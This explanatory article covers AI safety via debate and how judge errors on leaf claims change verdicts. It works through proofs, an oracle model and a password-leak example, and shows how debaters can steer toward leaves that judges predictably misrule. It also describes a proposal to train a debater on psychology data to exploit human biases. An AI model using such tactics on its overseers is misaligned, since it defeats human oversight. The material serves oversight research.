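# Judge error on atomic claims in AI safety via debate

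## How a debate between AIs depends on a judge

AI safety via debate is a method for training and supervising AI systems in which two systems, the debaters, argue over a question and a judge decides which of them won. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed it in *AI safety via debate* (2018) to address what researchers now call scalable oversight, the problem of how people can give accurate feedback on an AI system's work when that work is too long or too difficult for them to check.

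A common way to train a language model on human judgement is to show people its outputs, record which ones they prefer, and adjust the model accordingly. This requires raters who can tell good outputs from bad ones, which people can often do even for tasks they cannot perform themselves. For example, someone who cannot do a backflip can still see whether a robot has done one. But they may miss a flaw that makes a long proof or a large piece of software worthless, and would do better with a second system that points out flaws. That system may allege a flaw that does not exist, and the reply to it may also be wrong. Irving and colleagues see debate as the natural end of this regress, with the two sides continuing until they disagree about something small enough for the judge to settle.

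*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the idea with code review. One debater writes a large change to a program. The other claims that a certain function returns the wrong value on a certain input. The first traces the function step by step, and the second disputes one step, claiming that a library it calls behaves differently. The first cites the library's documentation, and the second replies that the version in use does not match it. The judge can then look up the version and decide without reading the rest of the change.

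Whether a debate favours the truth depends on Irving and colleagues' central claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". They treat this as an empirical question whose answer may vary by setting.

### From a claim to a leaf

Much of the theory concerns recursive debate, in which the narrowing-down follows fixed rules. By convention Alice defends a claim and Bob attacks it. Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, give a compact version. Leaving aside an extra rule that lets Bob reject an overly fragile argument, it runs like this:

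1. Alice states a claim.
2. Alice divides the claim into subclaims and states whether each one is true. Both sides have accepted beforehand a rule for combining these answers, and Alice loses at once if they do not add up to the original claim.
3. Bob picks one subclaim to dispute.
4. That subclaim becomes the new claim. Alice divides it, Bob picks again, and this goes on for a fixed number of rounds.
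5. The judge rules on the last subclaim. If the ruling agrees with what Alice said about it, Alice wins. Otherwise Bob wins.

The last subclaim is called a leaf claim, or atomic claim. It is a "leaf" because the possible divisions form a branching tree, with the indivisible claims at the tips. If Alice makes q subclaims in each of d rounds, the tree has qᵈ leaves, and the judge rules on only one of them.

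One leaf can give the judge evidence about the others because Bob chooses the route to it. Under the simplest combining rule, a claim is true exactly when all its subclaims are. If Alice's claim is false, at least one subclaim must be false, and Bob can pick it. He can do the same at each level until he reaches a false leaf. If the claim is true and Alice divides it truthfully, Bob has nothing false to pick, and every route ends at a true leaf. Irving and colleagues compare this to Go, where an amateur who could not assess a single professional move can still learn something about which of two professionals is stronger by watching one game to the end.

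In another of their examples, Alice states how many primes there are below some enormous x, and how many below x/2. If the total is wrong, the count for at least one half of the range must be wrong too, and Bob names that half. Alice then gives a count up to its midpoint, Bob names a quarter, and the two debaters repeat this until the range holds a single number. The judge could not have counted all the primes, but only has to add and subtract at each step and then check whether one number is prime. Halving works on computations in general, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues note that it reduces a computation of T steps to one step after log₂ T rounds.

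A debate can fail before it reaches the judge's last ruling, in ways that correct rulings on every leaf would not prevent. Bob may have good reason to think that an argument has a flaw but be unable to locate it. Barnes and Christiano, in *Debate update*, found that people playing the dishonest debater could often build such arguments, known as obfuscated arguments. For some problems, Li and colleagues avoid this difficulty by having Bob pick at random with carefully calculated odds. A debater can also divide a claim into subclaims dishonestly. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, worry about a debater who defines the same term differently in different subclaims, since a judge who sees only leaves might never notice.

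### An invented example with 1,024 leaf claims

Suppose a company wants to know whether a program ever leaks a user's password. The program has 1,024 routines, and a leak happens only if some routine writes a password outside a protected store. Alice claims that the program never leaks a password. Her claim divides into two subclaims, one about routines 1 to 512 and one about routines 513 to 1,024. Each of those divides in two again, and after ten halvings every claim concerns a single routine, because 2¹⁰ = 1,024.

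Now suppose that routine 700 copies passwords into an error log, and Bob has found this. Bob disputes the claim about routines 513 to 1,024, then the one about 513 to 768, then 641 to 768, and so on down to the one about 699 to 700. His tenth choice is the claim that routine 700 never writes a password outside the protected store. The judge reads that one routine, sees the error log, and rules the claim false, so Bob wins. Alice has made 20 of the 2,046 subclaims in the full tree, and the judge has read less than 0.1% of the program.

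This saving depends on the judge being right about routine 700. If the judge mistakes the error log for part of the protected store, the judge will uphold the claim, Alice will win, and the company will conclude that the program is safe. Nobody checks the other 1,023 routines, and checking them would not help because they are harmless.

### Rewards and winning strategies

A debate is a zero-sum game, so one debater's gain is the other's loss. In the simplest scoring, the winner gets +1 and the loser gets −1. During training, the debaters play many games and are adjusted to raise their expected scores, much as Go programs improve by playing against themselves. The judge's verdict alone decides the score. It isn't checked against a list of true answers, since developers who had one would have little need for a debate. Alice therefore gets the same +1 whether the judge correctly upholds a true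 claim or mistakenly upholds a false one.

In the original proposal, both debaters choose their answers freely and may choose the same one, so neither has to lie. The hope is that training will teach each of them that being honest helps it win. Experiments often assign the sides instead, so one debater has to defend a wrong answer. Irving and colleagues also expected human time to be scarce, so they suggested training a judge model to predict human verdicts and letting it judge most of the debates.

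The formal counterpart of "honesty pays" is that the honest debater has a winning strategy. A strategy is a complete plan, with a move ready for every situation that the opponent can create, and it is a winning one if it secures victory whatever the opponent does. For a debate of two moves on a question q, Irving and colleagues write the condition for Alice as

∃x ∀y H(q, x, y) = 1

Alice can force a win if there is an opening statement x such that, for every reply y from Bob, the judge H rules in her favour. If no such x exists, Bob has a winning reply to every opening. Longer debates add more alternations of "there is" and "for every". *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) bases its definition of a correct debate on the same pattern. Whenever the right answer is yes, the debater arguing for yes must be able to force that verdict, and the same must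 hold for no.

In the password example, Bob can win against a leaky program by always disputing a half that contains a leaking routine. If the program has no leaks, Alice can win by telling the truth. Both strategies work only if the judge evaluates the final routine correctly and the debaters are able to carry them out. Training may not find a winning strategy even when one exists.

If the judge's answers vary by chance, no strategy can guarantee a win. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, instead only bound the probability that Alice wins. Completeness requires that an honest Alice win with probability at least c when the claim is true, whatever Bob does. Soundness requires that Alice win with probability at most s when the claim is false and Bob is honest, whatever Alice does. Because c is above one half and s is below it, repeating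 the debate and taking the majority outcome widens the gap between them.

### The human oracle

The H in that formula stands for a person. To prove anything about debate, theorists need a mathematical substitute for the human judge, and they use an oracle: a black box that answers any question in a single step, and whose workings nobody can inspect. A post from the UK AI Security Institute, *dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, defines the human oracle as a function

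H: X → ΔY

where X is the set of questions, Y the set of possible answers, and ΔY the set of probability distributions over those answers. Put a question to H and it returns an answer drawn from a distribution that belongs to that question. Asked whether routine 700 ever writes a password outside the protected store, H might return "yes" nine times in ten and "no" the tenth time. The 2018 proposal used a simpler H that gives each question one fixed answer, true or false.

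In the 2023 model, both the debaters and the final check may consult H. At the final check, a human rater answers. A debater instead predicts what a rater would say, based on its training data and earlier debates. Only the raters' answers count as human work, so debate requires little of it. The theory therefore already assumes that debaters have a good model of the judge, which may well include the judge's mistakes.

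A debate can use the oracle sparingly without being recursive. In the basic protocol in *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, one debater writes out every step of a computation, including the predicted human answers, and the other points to a single step as wrong. Checking that step takes at most one question to H. The paper's running example is a review of studies on caffeine and learning, where a human has to decide questions such as whether a study has clear methodological flaws. The 2026 paper on query counts gives a purely mechanical example, in which Alice writes down the value of every gate in a logic circuit and Bob points to one gate. For a circuit of 1,024 gates, the check requires reading at most 13 bits, ten to find the gate and three to test it.

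Buhl and colleagues define the right outcome of a debate as the result of an imaginary process, M, which constructs every possible breakdown of the question, follows every subclaim to the bottom and calls on human judges, or simulations of them, at every leaf. In the password example, M would include showing the judge all 1,024 routines. M is infeasible to run on a hard question, and debate is meant to reach the same result along a single branch. Even a flawless protocol therefore delivers only what M would have delivered, and that result is no better than the judges' answers at the leaves.

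### Ruling on a leaf and ruling on a transcript

In many debates the judge reads the whole exchange and picks a winner, rather than ruling on a single leaf claim. The original 2018 game had this form. In its best-known example, Alice recommends Alaska for a holiday and Bob recommends Bali. Alice objects that the passport for Bali will not arrive in time, and Bob answers that an expedited service takes only two weeks. The dispute has narrowed to passports, but the judge still sees all four statements and rules on where to go. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019), which uses the same example, explains that this might work because a strong enough judge can follow arguments they could not have invented, checking whether the arguments are consistent with one another and with facts a person can verify. This requires much more of the judge than ruling on one leaf claim.

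Recent experiments have also used whole-transcript rulings. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had 369 people each judge one debate about a detective story they had not read. The debate ran to six turns, and participants had to mark every turn as read before naming the culprit. AI judges can face the same kind of task. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), a study of training on another AI system's feedback, a weaker model judges a stronger one and is told to decide by whether the final answer is correct. A judge that spots a flaw in the reasoning may then have to work out the answer itself, which a leaf ruling would not require.

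Some designs fall in between. *Writeup*, by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, reports on 2019 experiments at OpenAI in which people debated physics puzzles before judges without the relevant expertise. In free-form debates, the dishonest side could dodge questions and steer attention away from the weak part of its case, so the researchers introduced rounds. In each round, both sides make a short argument of two to four claims and object to the other's argument, and one contested objection becomes the subject of the next round. The judge decides the whole debate on the last and narrowest round, but may also read the earlier rounds because the final claims can be hard to understand without them.

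Leaf rulings and transcript rulings differ in the input to the oracle H. For a leaf ruling, the input is one question, and the distribution of answers depends only on that question. For a transcript ruling, the input is everything both sides have said, so order, length, tone and jargon can all affect the verdict. If an experiment finds that judges favour the longer speech, that is direct evidence about transcript rulings, but applying it to leaf rulings takes a further argument, because the model includes no speeches there. Such an argument may be available, since a debater still chooses the words of a leaf claim, and a judge who needs earlier rounds to understand it will take in some of the rhetoric along with the context. Inferring the reliability of transcript rulings from that of leaf rulings is just as uncertain, because someone who reliably answers narrow questions about code may still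 fail to follow a six-turn argument.

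## What the correctness proofs assume about the judge's answers

Every theorem about debate shows that the honest debater can win if the judge answers correctly wherever the rules call for an answer. The proofs differ in what "correctly" means, which answers must be correct, and how many answers a single debate uses.

### Debate and PSPACE

Irving and colleagues used complexity theory, which sorts problems by the time or memory a computer needs to solve them, to estimate what kinds of problems debate could solve. An algorithm runs in polynomial time if the number of steps it takes grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length, such as n² or n³ for a question of n letters. PSPACE is the class of yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. These problems can be very hard, because a computer can keep overwriting its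 memory, and even 100 bits can pass through 2¹⁰⁰ different states. One example is whether the first player can force a win from a given Go position when the number of turns is limited. A computer could try every line of play while remembering only the current one, but this would take too long to be practical.

*AI safety via debate* proves that for any problem in PSPACE, one can choose a polynomial-time judge with which optimal play gives the right answer. In this theorem, an algorithm H replaces the human judge, and the debaters can compute anything. On its own, H can answer only questions that are easy to solve. If one debater proposes a solution, H can also handle questions whose solutions are easy to check, such as a very large sudoku. A second debater's reply extends the range again, and a polynomial number of moves extends it to all of PSPACE.

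Their proof takes two sentences and rests on a textbook result. For any PSPACE problem, there is an algorithm H and a number of moves n such that the answer to a question q is yes exactly when

∃x₀ ∀x₁ … ∃xₙ₋₁ H(q, x₀, …, xₙ₋₁) = 1

The halving trick from the prime-counting example shows why such a formula exists. A program with S bits of memory that is still running after 2ˢ steps has repeated a state and will never stop. So a program that answers yes must reach a "yes" state from its starting state within 2ˢ steps. Alice names the state halfway through the run ("there is a middle state"), and Bob picks the half he wants her to justify ("for either half"). After S rounds, a single step of the program is left, and H can check it.

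In the second sentence of the proof, this formula becomes a debate between Alice and Bob, with H as the judge. This step relies on the judge being correct. The textbook result gives one particular H, and the theorem lets us choose it as the judge. Developers running a real debate can't choose the judge this way, because they have to use people or a model trained to predict people.

Suppose that the people actually available rule according to some other function, H′. Optimal play then reveals whether

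∃x₀ ∀x₁ … ∃xₙ₋₁ H′(q, x₀, …, xₙ₋₁) = 1

If H′ agrees with H on every possible debate, this is the right answer to q. If they disagree on any debate, the proof no longer guarantees that the answer is right. The input to H is the question together with every move, so a "leaf" in this proof is a complete debate. With n one-bit moves there are 2ⁿ complete debates, and the proof assumes the judge is right about all of them.

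In *Debate Minus Factored Cognition*, Abram Demski describes the judge in this argument as perfect but limited in resources. He points out that the judge must also accept a debater's claims about large computations until the other debater disputes them, which makes sense only if at least one of the two is honest. In the prime-counting debate, the game could not continue if the judge refused to accept any count they could not verify. Demski thinks it strange to expect a person to accept claims in this way, and would rather have the judge assess each claim on its merits.

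### A debate with four leaves

A small example shows which rulings matter. Let x and y each be 0 (false) or 1 (true), and suppose Alice defends the statement "there is an x such that for every y, x or y is true". Alice picks x, then Bob picks y, and the judge rules on whether "x or y" is true. Alice's statement is true because if she picks x = 1, "x or y" is true whatever Bob picks.

| Leaf (x, y) | Correct ruling on "x or y" | If the judge gets only this leaf wrong |
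|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | false | Alice picks 1 and still wins |
| (0, 1) | true | Alice picks 1 and still wins |
| (1, 0) | true | Bob answers 1 with 0, and Alice loses |
| (1, 1) | true | Bob answers 1 with 1, and Alice loses |

In the last two cases, Alice cannot avoid losing by picking x = 0, because Bob then also picks 0 and the judge correctly rules that "0 or 0" is false. The judge is right about three of the four leaves in every row, but this 75% accuracy doesn't determine whether its verdict is right. Under optimal play, it always reaches the right verdict if the error is in the top half of the table, and always the wrong one if it is in the bottom half.

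The error on (1, 1) also shows that optimal play involves knowing how the judge will rule. Without that knowledge, Bob would have no reason to pick y = 1, since it makes both halves of "x or y" true.

False statements can win in the same way. If we replace "or" with "and", the statement becomes false, because Bob can answer either choice of x with y = 0. But if the judge wrongly accepts "1 and 0", Alice can win by picking x = 1, because both of Bob's replies then lose. A single error on any of the other three leaves doesn't change the outcome.

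The number of rulings that matter depends on how the subclaims combine. Li and colleagues note that when a claim requires all its subclaims to be true, and all of them are, changing any one overturns the result. In the password example, a program with no leaks has 1,024 true leaves. If the judge is wrong about one of them, Bob can steer the debate to that leaf and win, even though the judge would be right about 99.9% of the routines.

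### Doubly-efficient debate with a deterministic oracle

The 2018 theorem puts no limit on how much the debaters compute. In the halving argument, an honest Alice might need to know the state of a program after 2⁹⁹ steps. In their 2023 paper on doubly-efficient debate, Brown-Cohen and colleagues wanted a game that an honest debater could realistically play. In their model, the honest debaters work in polynomial time and the judge does much less work than they do, but the dishonest debater may still compute without limit.

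The debate is about a fixed procedure M, which takes T steps and may query the human oracle O. M could be a set of written instructions for checking a contract clause by clause. Alice claims that M answers yes on the input x, and Bob disputes this. In the simplest case the oracle is deterministic, meaning it always gives the same answer to the same question.

The debate follows the protocol from the caffeine example. Alice writes out every step of M, and Bob, who also runs M, names one she got wrong. The verifier reruns that step and needs a human answer only if the step is a question for the oracle.

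The debaters' work grows in proportion to T log T, and the verifier's only in proportion to l log T, where l is the length of a question to the oracle. The number of human answers stays constant, so a contract check that calls on human judgement 10,000 times needs no more human answers than one that calls on it ten times.

This version allows cross-examination, in which the verifier can read selected parts of the transcript and the parties can question copies of a debater that cannot communicate with each other. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also give a version based on halving, without cross-examination. Its verifier reads about log T snapshots of M's entire memory but still asks a human at most one question.

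The proof that honesty wins has two cases. If M outputs yes, an honest Alice's record has no wrong step, so it passes the check wherever Bob points. If M outputs no but Alice's record ends in yes, at least one step must be wrong, and Bob can find it by running M himself. Both cases assume that when the verifier repeats a step, it gets the result M prescribes. For an addition, this only requires the verifier to add correctly, but for a human question, the rater's answer at the final check has to be the answer that O gives.

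In the theorem, the correct answer to x is defined as Mᴼ(x), the output of M when O supplies the human answers. The oracle's answer about a leaf cannot be wrong, because its answers help define the correct result, but Mᴼ(x) might not be the answer anyone wanted.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues motivate their model with laws and contracts, where misplaced commas have cost companies and governments millions. Suppose M queries a human rater about each clause of a contract, to find out whether the punctuation could change the meaning. The rater overlooks a comma in clause 17. Alice claims that the contract is sound, Bob points to clause 17, the rater sees nothing wrong, and Alice wins. Measured against the rater's answers, the debate has worked as the theorem guarantees, but it has failed if the standard is what a court would decide. In general, a debate judged by a rater H returns Mᴴ(x), which is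 the answer the company needs only if the rater's mistakes don't change M's output.

The theorem cannot rule such mistakes out, because it holds for every oracle. Its guarantee is the same for a careful rater, a careless one, and a list of answers fixed in advance by coin tosses. Complexity theorists say that a theorem that holds for every oracle relativises. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) explains why this property led researchers to use two debaters. An older theorem (IP = PSPACE) lets a single untrusted system convince a weak verifier of the answer to any PSPACE problem. But it requires a precise mathematical description of the whole problem, so it fails when part of the problem is a black box, such as human judgement. Irving and colleagues' theorem still holds when a black box is added.

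### How little the judge has to read

In their 2026 paper on query counts, Brown-Cohen and colleagues define the debate query complexity of a function f, written DQC(f), as the smallest number of bits that a verifier must read to decide f correctly in some debate. The bits can come from the input or from the debaters' messages. DQC(f) does not depend on how long the messages are or how much computation the debaters use.

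Their main result is

PSPACE/poly = {f : DQC(f) ≤ O(log n)}

where n is the length of the input. PSPACE/poly is PSPACE with one addition: for each input length, the algorithm receives a fixed piece of advice of polynomial size. The functions that debate can decide efficiently are thus exactly those for which the verifier can get by with reading a number of bits proportional to log n.

To prove that so few bits are enough, Brown-Cohen and colleagues start with a debate whose verifier does a lot of computation. They write that computation as a circuit of m logic gates and have the debaters argue over it by the gate-checking method from the earlier example, so the new verifier reads only log₂ m + 3 bits. The number of bits also has a lower limit, because a verifier that reads ℓ bits can reach at most about 2ˡ different positions across all the values those bits could take. If f depends on all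 n bits of its input, the verifier must be able to reach each of them, so ℓ must be at least about log₂ n.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues estimate that an input of a million bits requires around 20 queries, regardless of how complex the problem is. That figure is log₂ of a million, which is closer to the minimum number of queries than to a number guaranteed to be enough. Under their formula, a verifier whose circuit had n³ gates would need about 63 queries, which is still very few for a circuit of a billion billion gates.

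Because the verifier reads so few bits, misreading even one can change the verdict. In the earlier circuit of 1,024 gates, ten of the 13 bits identify the gate. If Bob points to gate 700 and the verifier misreads the first of those ten bits, it will test gate 188 instead. It may find nothing wrong there and rule for Alice. If each reading had an independent 1% chance of error, the chance of at least one error in 13 readings would be about 12%, although not every error would change the verdict.

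The verifier in this paper is a computer, which rarely misreads a bit. It looks up positions in a transcript and compares three values with the rule for a gate. None of its queries requires a human judgement, so "20 queries" does not mean "20 human judgements". Brown-Cohen and colleagues list the effect of adding questions about human values as an open problem. The paper therefore provides no evidence that human answers are right.

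Doubly-efficient debate counts human answers, and its verdict can depend on a single one. If the judge gets that answer wrong, no other answer in the same debate can correct the verdict. The relevant error rate is the judge's error rate on the questions that debaters choose to dispute, which may be much higher than on a random sample of steps from M.

The low count does make it practical to ask the same question more than once. An overseer who can collect 200 human answers could put the deciding question to 200 people, rather than having one person check 200 of 10,000 steps. In the deterministic model this doesn't help, because the oracle gives the same answer each time. With real people it can help to the extent that they make different mistakes.

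### What the leaf assumption claims

Li and colleagues give the most explicit version of the assumption. In their definition of a tree of subclaims, every leaf has a single question q to the oracle such that

L(leaf) = O(q)

where L gives the true answer and O gives the human one. Unlike in the 2023 theorem, the true answer and the human answer appear here as separate things that have to match. Both halves of Li and colleagues' proof use the equation at the last step. When Alice is honest, her answer at the leaf is true, so the oracle agrees with her and she wins. When she has lied and Bob has followed the lie down to a false leaf, her answer there differs from the truth, so it differs from the oracle's answer and she loses.

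These two uses differ in how much they require of the judge. An honest Alice needs only one good way to divide up her claim, and she can look for one whose leaves people find easy to judge. The second half of the proof has to hold against any strategy a dishonest Alice might use, so the judge must be right at every leaf she could lead to, including leaves she designed to be confusing.

Rohin Shah, commenting on *Debate Minus Factored Cognition*, describes a similar assumption. For any question, there must be some way to break down the correct answer so that a human can verify each leaf. Given the correct smaller answers, the human must also be able to verify the correct larger answer and must never verify a wrong one. Judging the leaves correctly is therefore not enough, because someone must also recognise whether they establish the original claim. Li and colleagues use a combining rule for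 this step, and require that people can easily check that the rule works.

The assumption is a premise of the theorems, so proving them provides no evidence that people are reliable on hard questions, or even on most easy ones. Buhl and colleagues also treat it as a premise in their safety case, listing "good human input" as an ingredient separate from debate itself.

Irving and colleagues draw a somewhat stronger conclusion from the PSPACE argument. They think it indicates a threshold of judge performance above which only the debaters' abilities limit what debate can do, and they ask whether humans are above it. If performance means the share of correct rulings, the theorem supports no threshold short of perfection, because a true claim can lose every time even if the judge is right about 1,023 of 1,024 leaves. But the theorem does not show that debate needs a perfect judge, since half of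 the possible single errors in the four-leaf example were harmless.

The researchers who proved these results do not believe that real judges meet the assumption. Chen and colleagues, for example, see little meaning in an output that depends on every human answer being right. The 2023 paper also has a theorem for an oracle that answers at random, but Brown-Cohen and colleagues left open whether debate still works when the oracle is simply wrong on some questions. They suggested two versions of the problem, one in which the wrong answers can fall on any limited set of questions and one in which that set is random.

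## Three kinds of judge error and how each changes the verdict

An oracle that answers at random and an oracle that is always wrong about certain questions can have the same error rate. They affect a debate differently because the debaters choose which question the judge will face. An error that nobody can foresee spoils a debate about as often as it occurs on average, but one that a debater can foresee may decide every debate that the debater can steer to that question.

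Routine 700 copies passwords into an error log. A judge who calls it harmless may have skimmed past the line that writes the log, and would catch it on another reading. This kind of error is random noise, where the same judge gives different answers to the same question.

The judge may instead have an individual bias, a mistaken view that few colleagues share, for instance that every file in a certain folder is encrypted. That judge will call routine 700 harmless every time, while most others won't.

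The mistake may also be a shared bias, meaning that nearly everyone makes it. For example, if the function that writes the log has a misleading name, such as "secure write", most judges may think the log is part of the protected store.

The human oracle H: X → ΔY has room for all of these. Let e(q) be the probability that H gives the wrong answer to the question q. If H stands for one particular judge, noise gives a value of e(q) between 0 and 1, and a bias of either sort gives a value of 1. If H stands for a pool of judges, with a different person answering each time, then a bias that a tenth of the pool holds gives e(q) = 0.1, exactly like noise at that rate. To keep the cases apart, we can give each judge j a separate error probability eⱼ(q):

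| Error on routine 700 | eⱼ(q) | One judge answers ten times | Ten judges answer once each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 0.1 for every judge | About one wrong answer | About one wrong answer |
| Individual bias | 1 for a tenth of judges, 0 for the rest | Ten wrong answers or none, depending on the judge | About one wrong answer |
| Shared bias | 1 for nine-tenths of judges, 0 for the rest | Ten wrong answers from most judges | About nine wrong answers |

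To tell noise from individual bias, a researcher must ask the same person the same question more than once. To detect a shared bias, the researcher must know the right answer, because agreement looks the same whether the panel is right or wrong. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found shared errors among AI judges. In the half of its labelled examples where the judges agreed most, their errors had an average correlation of 0.34, and the whole panel provided only about as much evidence as 2.5 independent judges. Human judges also share errors. Liu and colleagues note that even trained judges show anchoring (an early number or impression pulls later estimates towards it), hindsight bias and mistakes in statistical reasoning.

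### Sensitivity and criterion

An error rate also doesn't show which way a judge errs. In an asymmetric debate, a dishonest Alice wins if the judge accepts a false leaf, and a dishonest Bob wins if the judge rejects a true one. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to describe how people detect faint signals, provides separate measures of how well a judge tells true claims from false ones and how readily the judge says "true" in general.

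The theory supposes that each claim leaves the judge with an impression of how true it seems, which we can write as a number. The numbers for true claims form a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and the numbers for false claims form an identical curve lower down. The distance between the two peaks is the judge's sensitivity, d′ ("d-prime"). The judge accepts every claim whose number exceeds a cut-off, the criterion c, which is measured from the midpoint between the peaks. A lenient judge has a negative c and a strict judge a positive one. Both quantities follow from the hit rate, which is the share of true claims that the judge accepts, and the false-alarm rate, which is the share of false claims that the judge accepts:

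d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −½ [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

The function z converts a proportion into a distance along the bell curve, so that z(0.5) = 0, z(0.8) ≈ 0.842 and z(0.4) ≈ −0.253. A judge who accepts 80% of true claims and 40% of false ones therefore has a d′ of about 1.10 and a c of about −0.29.

If half of all claims are false, this lenient judge rules correctly 70% of the time. A strict judge with the same d′ and a c of +0.29 would accept 60% of true claims and 20% of false ones, so it would also be right 70% of the time. But a dishonest Alice with a typical false leaf wins 40% of the time before the lenient judge and only 20% before the strict one. The strict judge is worse for an honest Alice with a true leaf, because it rejects 40% of true leaves, while the lenient judge rejects 20%.

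The AI judges in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) mostly erred by accepting wrong answers. In 14 of 20 experimental conditions, this made up at least 70% of their errors. In one condition with 982 debates, 13.5% of rulings accepted a wrong answer and 3.4% rejected a right one. These shares also depend on how many answers were wrong to begin with, so they suggest a bias towards accepting answers (a negative c) but don't give the value of c.

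A proposal on an AI alignment forum would apply signal detection theory to debate judges. Judges would rate the truth of every subclaim on a slider and state their confidence before naming a winner, so that researchers could calculate d′ from the subclaim ratings as well as score the final verdict. A second measure, meta-d′, would show how well a judge's confidence tracks accuracy. Under the proposal, a ratio of meta-d′ to d′ of about 0.8 is good and one below 0.5 is poor. One debater would train on data from more than 130 psychology tasks to get better at exploiting human biases, and a third AI system would flag subclaims that seem likely to exploit them. The post describes no completed experiment, and its author is unsure whether measuring judges this way matters for alignment.

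d′ alone does not distinguish noise from bias. Two judges who each accept 80% of true claims and 40% of false ones both have a d′ of 1.10, but their errors could follow different patterns. One might accept each false claim with a probability of 40%, so a dishonest Alice wins 40% of the time whichever leaf she steers towards. The other might always accept the same 40% of false claims, so Alice wins every time she reaches one of them.

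### How a 1% error rate can decide almost every debate

Suppose the program has no leaks, so all 1,024 leaves are true and Alice is honest. Each leaf independently has a 1% chance of being one the judge wrongly rejects, and the judge always gives the same answer on the same leaf. Bob wants to win with a false accusation.

If Bob chooses his route blindly, he ends at a leaf that the judge gets wrong 1% of the time. If he can predict the judge's answers, he only needs such a leaf to exist somewhere in the tree. The probability that it does is

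1 − 0.99¹⁰²⁴ ≈ 99.997%

On average there are about ten such leaves, and any one of them is enough. To keep Bob's chance under 5%, the error rate would have to be at most about 0.005% per leaf, or one error in 20,000 rulings. Each further halving doubles the number of leaves and so halves this limit. With 20 halvings instead of ten, the limit would be about one error in 20 million rulings.

A more lenient judge would not solve this. With a d′ of 1.10, a judge lenient enough to reject only 0.005% of true claims would accept 99.7% of false ones. Holding both error rates at 0.005% requires a d′ of about 7.8, compared with about 4.7 for 1%.

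Alice can exploit the judge in a similar way when her claim is false. Suppose that routine 700 does leak, and that Bob is honest and always finds the false leaf. If there is only one way to divide the claim, Alice wins when the judge happens to be wrong about that leaf, which has a probability of 1%. But Alice writes the subclaims. She could divide the program by routine, by the files it writes to or by the kind of user involved, and she could word each version in many ways. If she has 300 ways of splitting the claim, and each leads to one false leaf with its own independent 1% chance of fooling the judge, the probability that at least one of them works is

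1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 95%

An honest Alice can also choose among splits, but she needs one in which the judge gets every leaf right. Shorter arguments help her a great deal. With 300 independent splits, she has only about a 1% chance of finding one if each has 1,024 leaves, but she would almost certainly succeed if each had 256. An honest Bob benefits when a false claim leads to more than one false leaf. If each of the dishonest Alice's 300 splits contained two false leaves, the judge would have to get both wrong in the same split for her to win, and her chance would fall from 95% to about 3%.

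The effect of judge errors also depends on the rule for combining subclaims. Li and colleagues use the example of a claim that counts as true if a majority of 99 published papers support it. If exactly 50 do, a single wrong ruling can overturn the result, but if 66 do, it takes 17. With 66 supporters and a 1% error rate, the exhaustive process M, in which judges rule on every paper, would almost never get the wrong answer. A debate under the basic rules still could, because Alice loses if the judge contradicts her about the one paper Bob picks, and there is a 63% chance that the judge would contradict her about at least one. If Alice can also predict the judge, she can concede that paper and keep her majority with 65 supporters, although she then has to say something false about the paper.

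### When a debater can exploit an error

The calculations assume that a debater can predict which leaves the judge will get wrong, and that the rules allow the debater to steer the debate to them.

Bob can't predict where random errors will occur. If the judge has the same 1% chance of misreading any leaf, Bob wins 1% of the time, whether the program has ten routines or a million. This kind of error also leaves the incentives in training intact. If the judge errs with probability e and the scores are +1 and −1, Alice averages 1 − 2e at a true leaf and −(1 − 2e) at a false one, so she scores higher by being honest as long as e is below one half. Buhl and colleagues expect random errors to average out over training, and worry only about systematic ones. But a company that runs a single debate about a single program can't average out errors this way, so it has to accept the 1% risk or pay for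 more answers.

Even unpredictable errors can be useful to a debater if they are more common on some questions than on others. If judges misread 1% of short routines and 20% of long ones, Bob can't foresee any particular ruling, but he can improve his odds by steering the debate towards a long routine. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) also notes that a losing debater might complicate the game on purpose to make its outcome more variable, as people do in Go. Irving and colleagues suggest that judges could award graded scores instead of a win or loss, because a debater would then lose points for a move that adds variance but worsens the average result.

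Whether Bob can exploit an individual bias depends on what he knows about the judge. If one judge model rules on every debate, he can learn all its biases. If the company picks a person at random after the debaters have finished, a mistake that one judge in ten makes gives Bob only a 10% chance of winning. A shared bias helps him whoever the judge is, and he can learn it from other judges' rulings.

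Bob's predictions don't have to be very accurate. Suppose his model of the judge flags half of the leaves the judge would get wrong and 1% of those the judge would get right. In the program with no leaks, it would flag about five leaves correctly and ten incorrectly. If Bob picked a flagged leaf at random, he would win about a third of the time, compared with 1% if he picked from all the leaves at random. He might not even need data on human judges to build such a model. Liu and colleagues had an AI judge screen the debates for their human experiment, and kept only those in which a rhetorical trick shifted its verdict in the intended direction.

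The calculation's least realistic assumption is that errors are independent. A judge who mistakes one error log for protected storage will probably make the same mistake about others. If the 1,024 routines came in 16 groups of 64, and the judge was either right or wrong about each whole group, Bob would have about a 15% chance of finding an opening, although the average error rate would still be 1%. But grouped errors are also easier to learn, because Bob can infer from one mistaken ruling that the judge will be wrong about the other 63 leaves in the group. The 0.005% target hardly depends on independence, because an error rate below 0.05/1,024 keeps the chance that the judge is wrong about at least one leaf under 5%, however the errors are distributed.

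A protocol could choose the leaf at random instead of letting Bob steer. A dishonest Bob could then no longer seek out the judge's errors, and would win only 1% of the time. But an honest Bob could no longer seek out Alice's errors either, and would reach the leak in routine 700 in only one debate out of 1,024.

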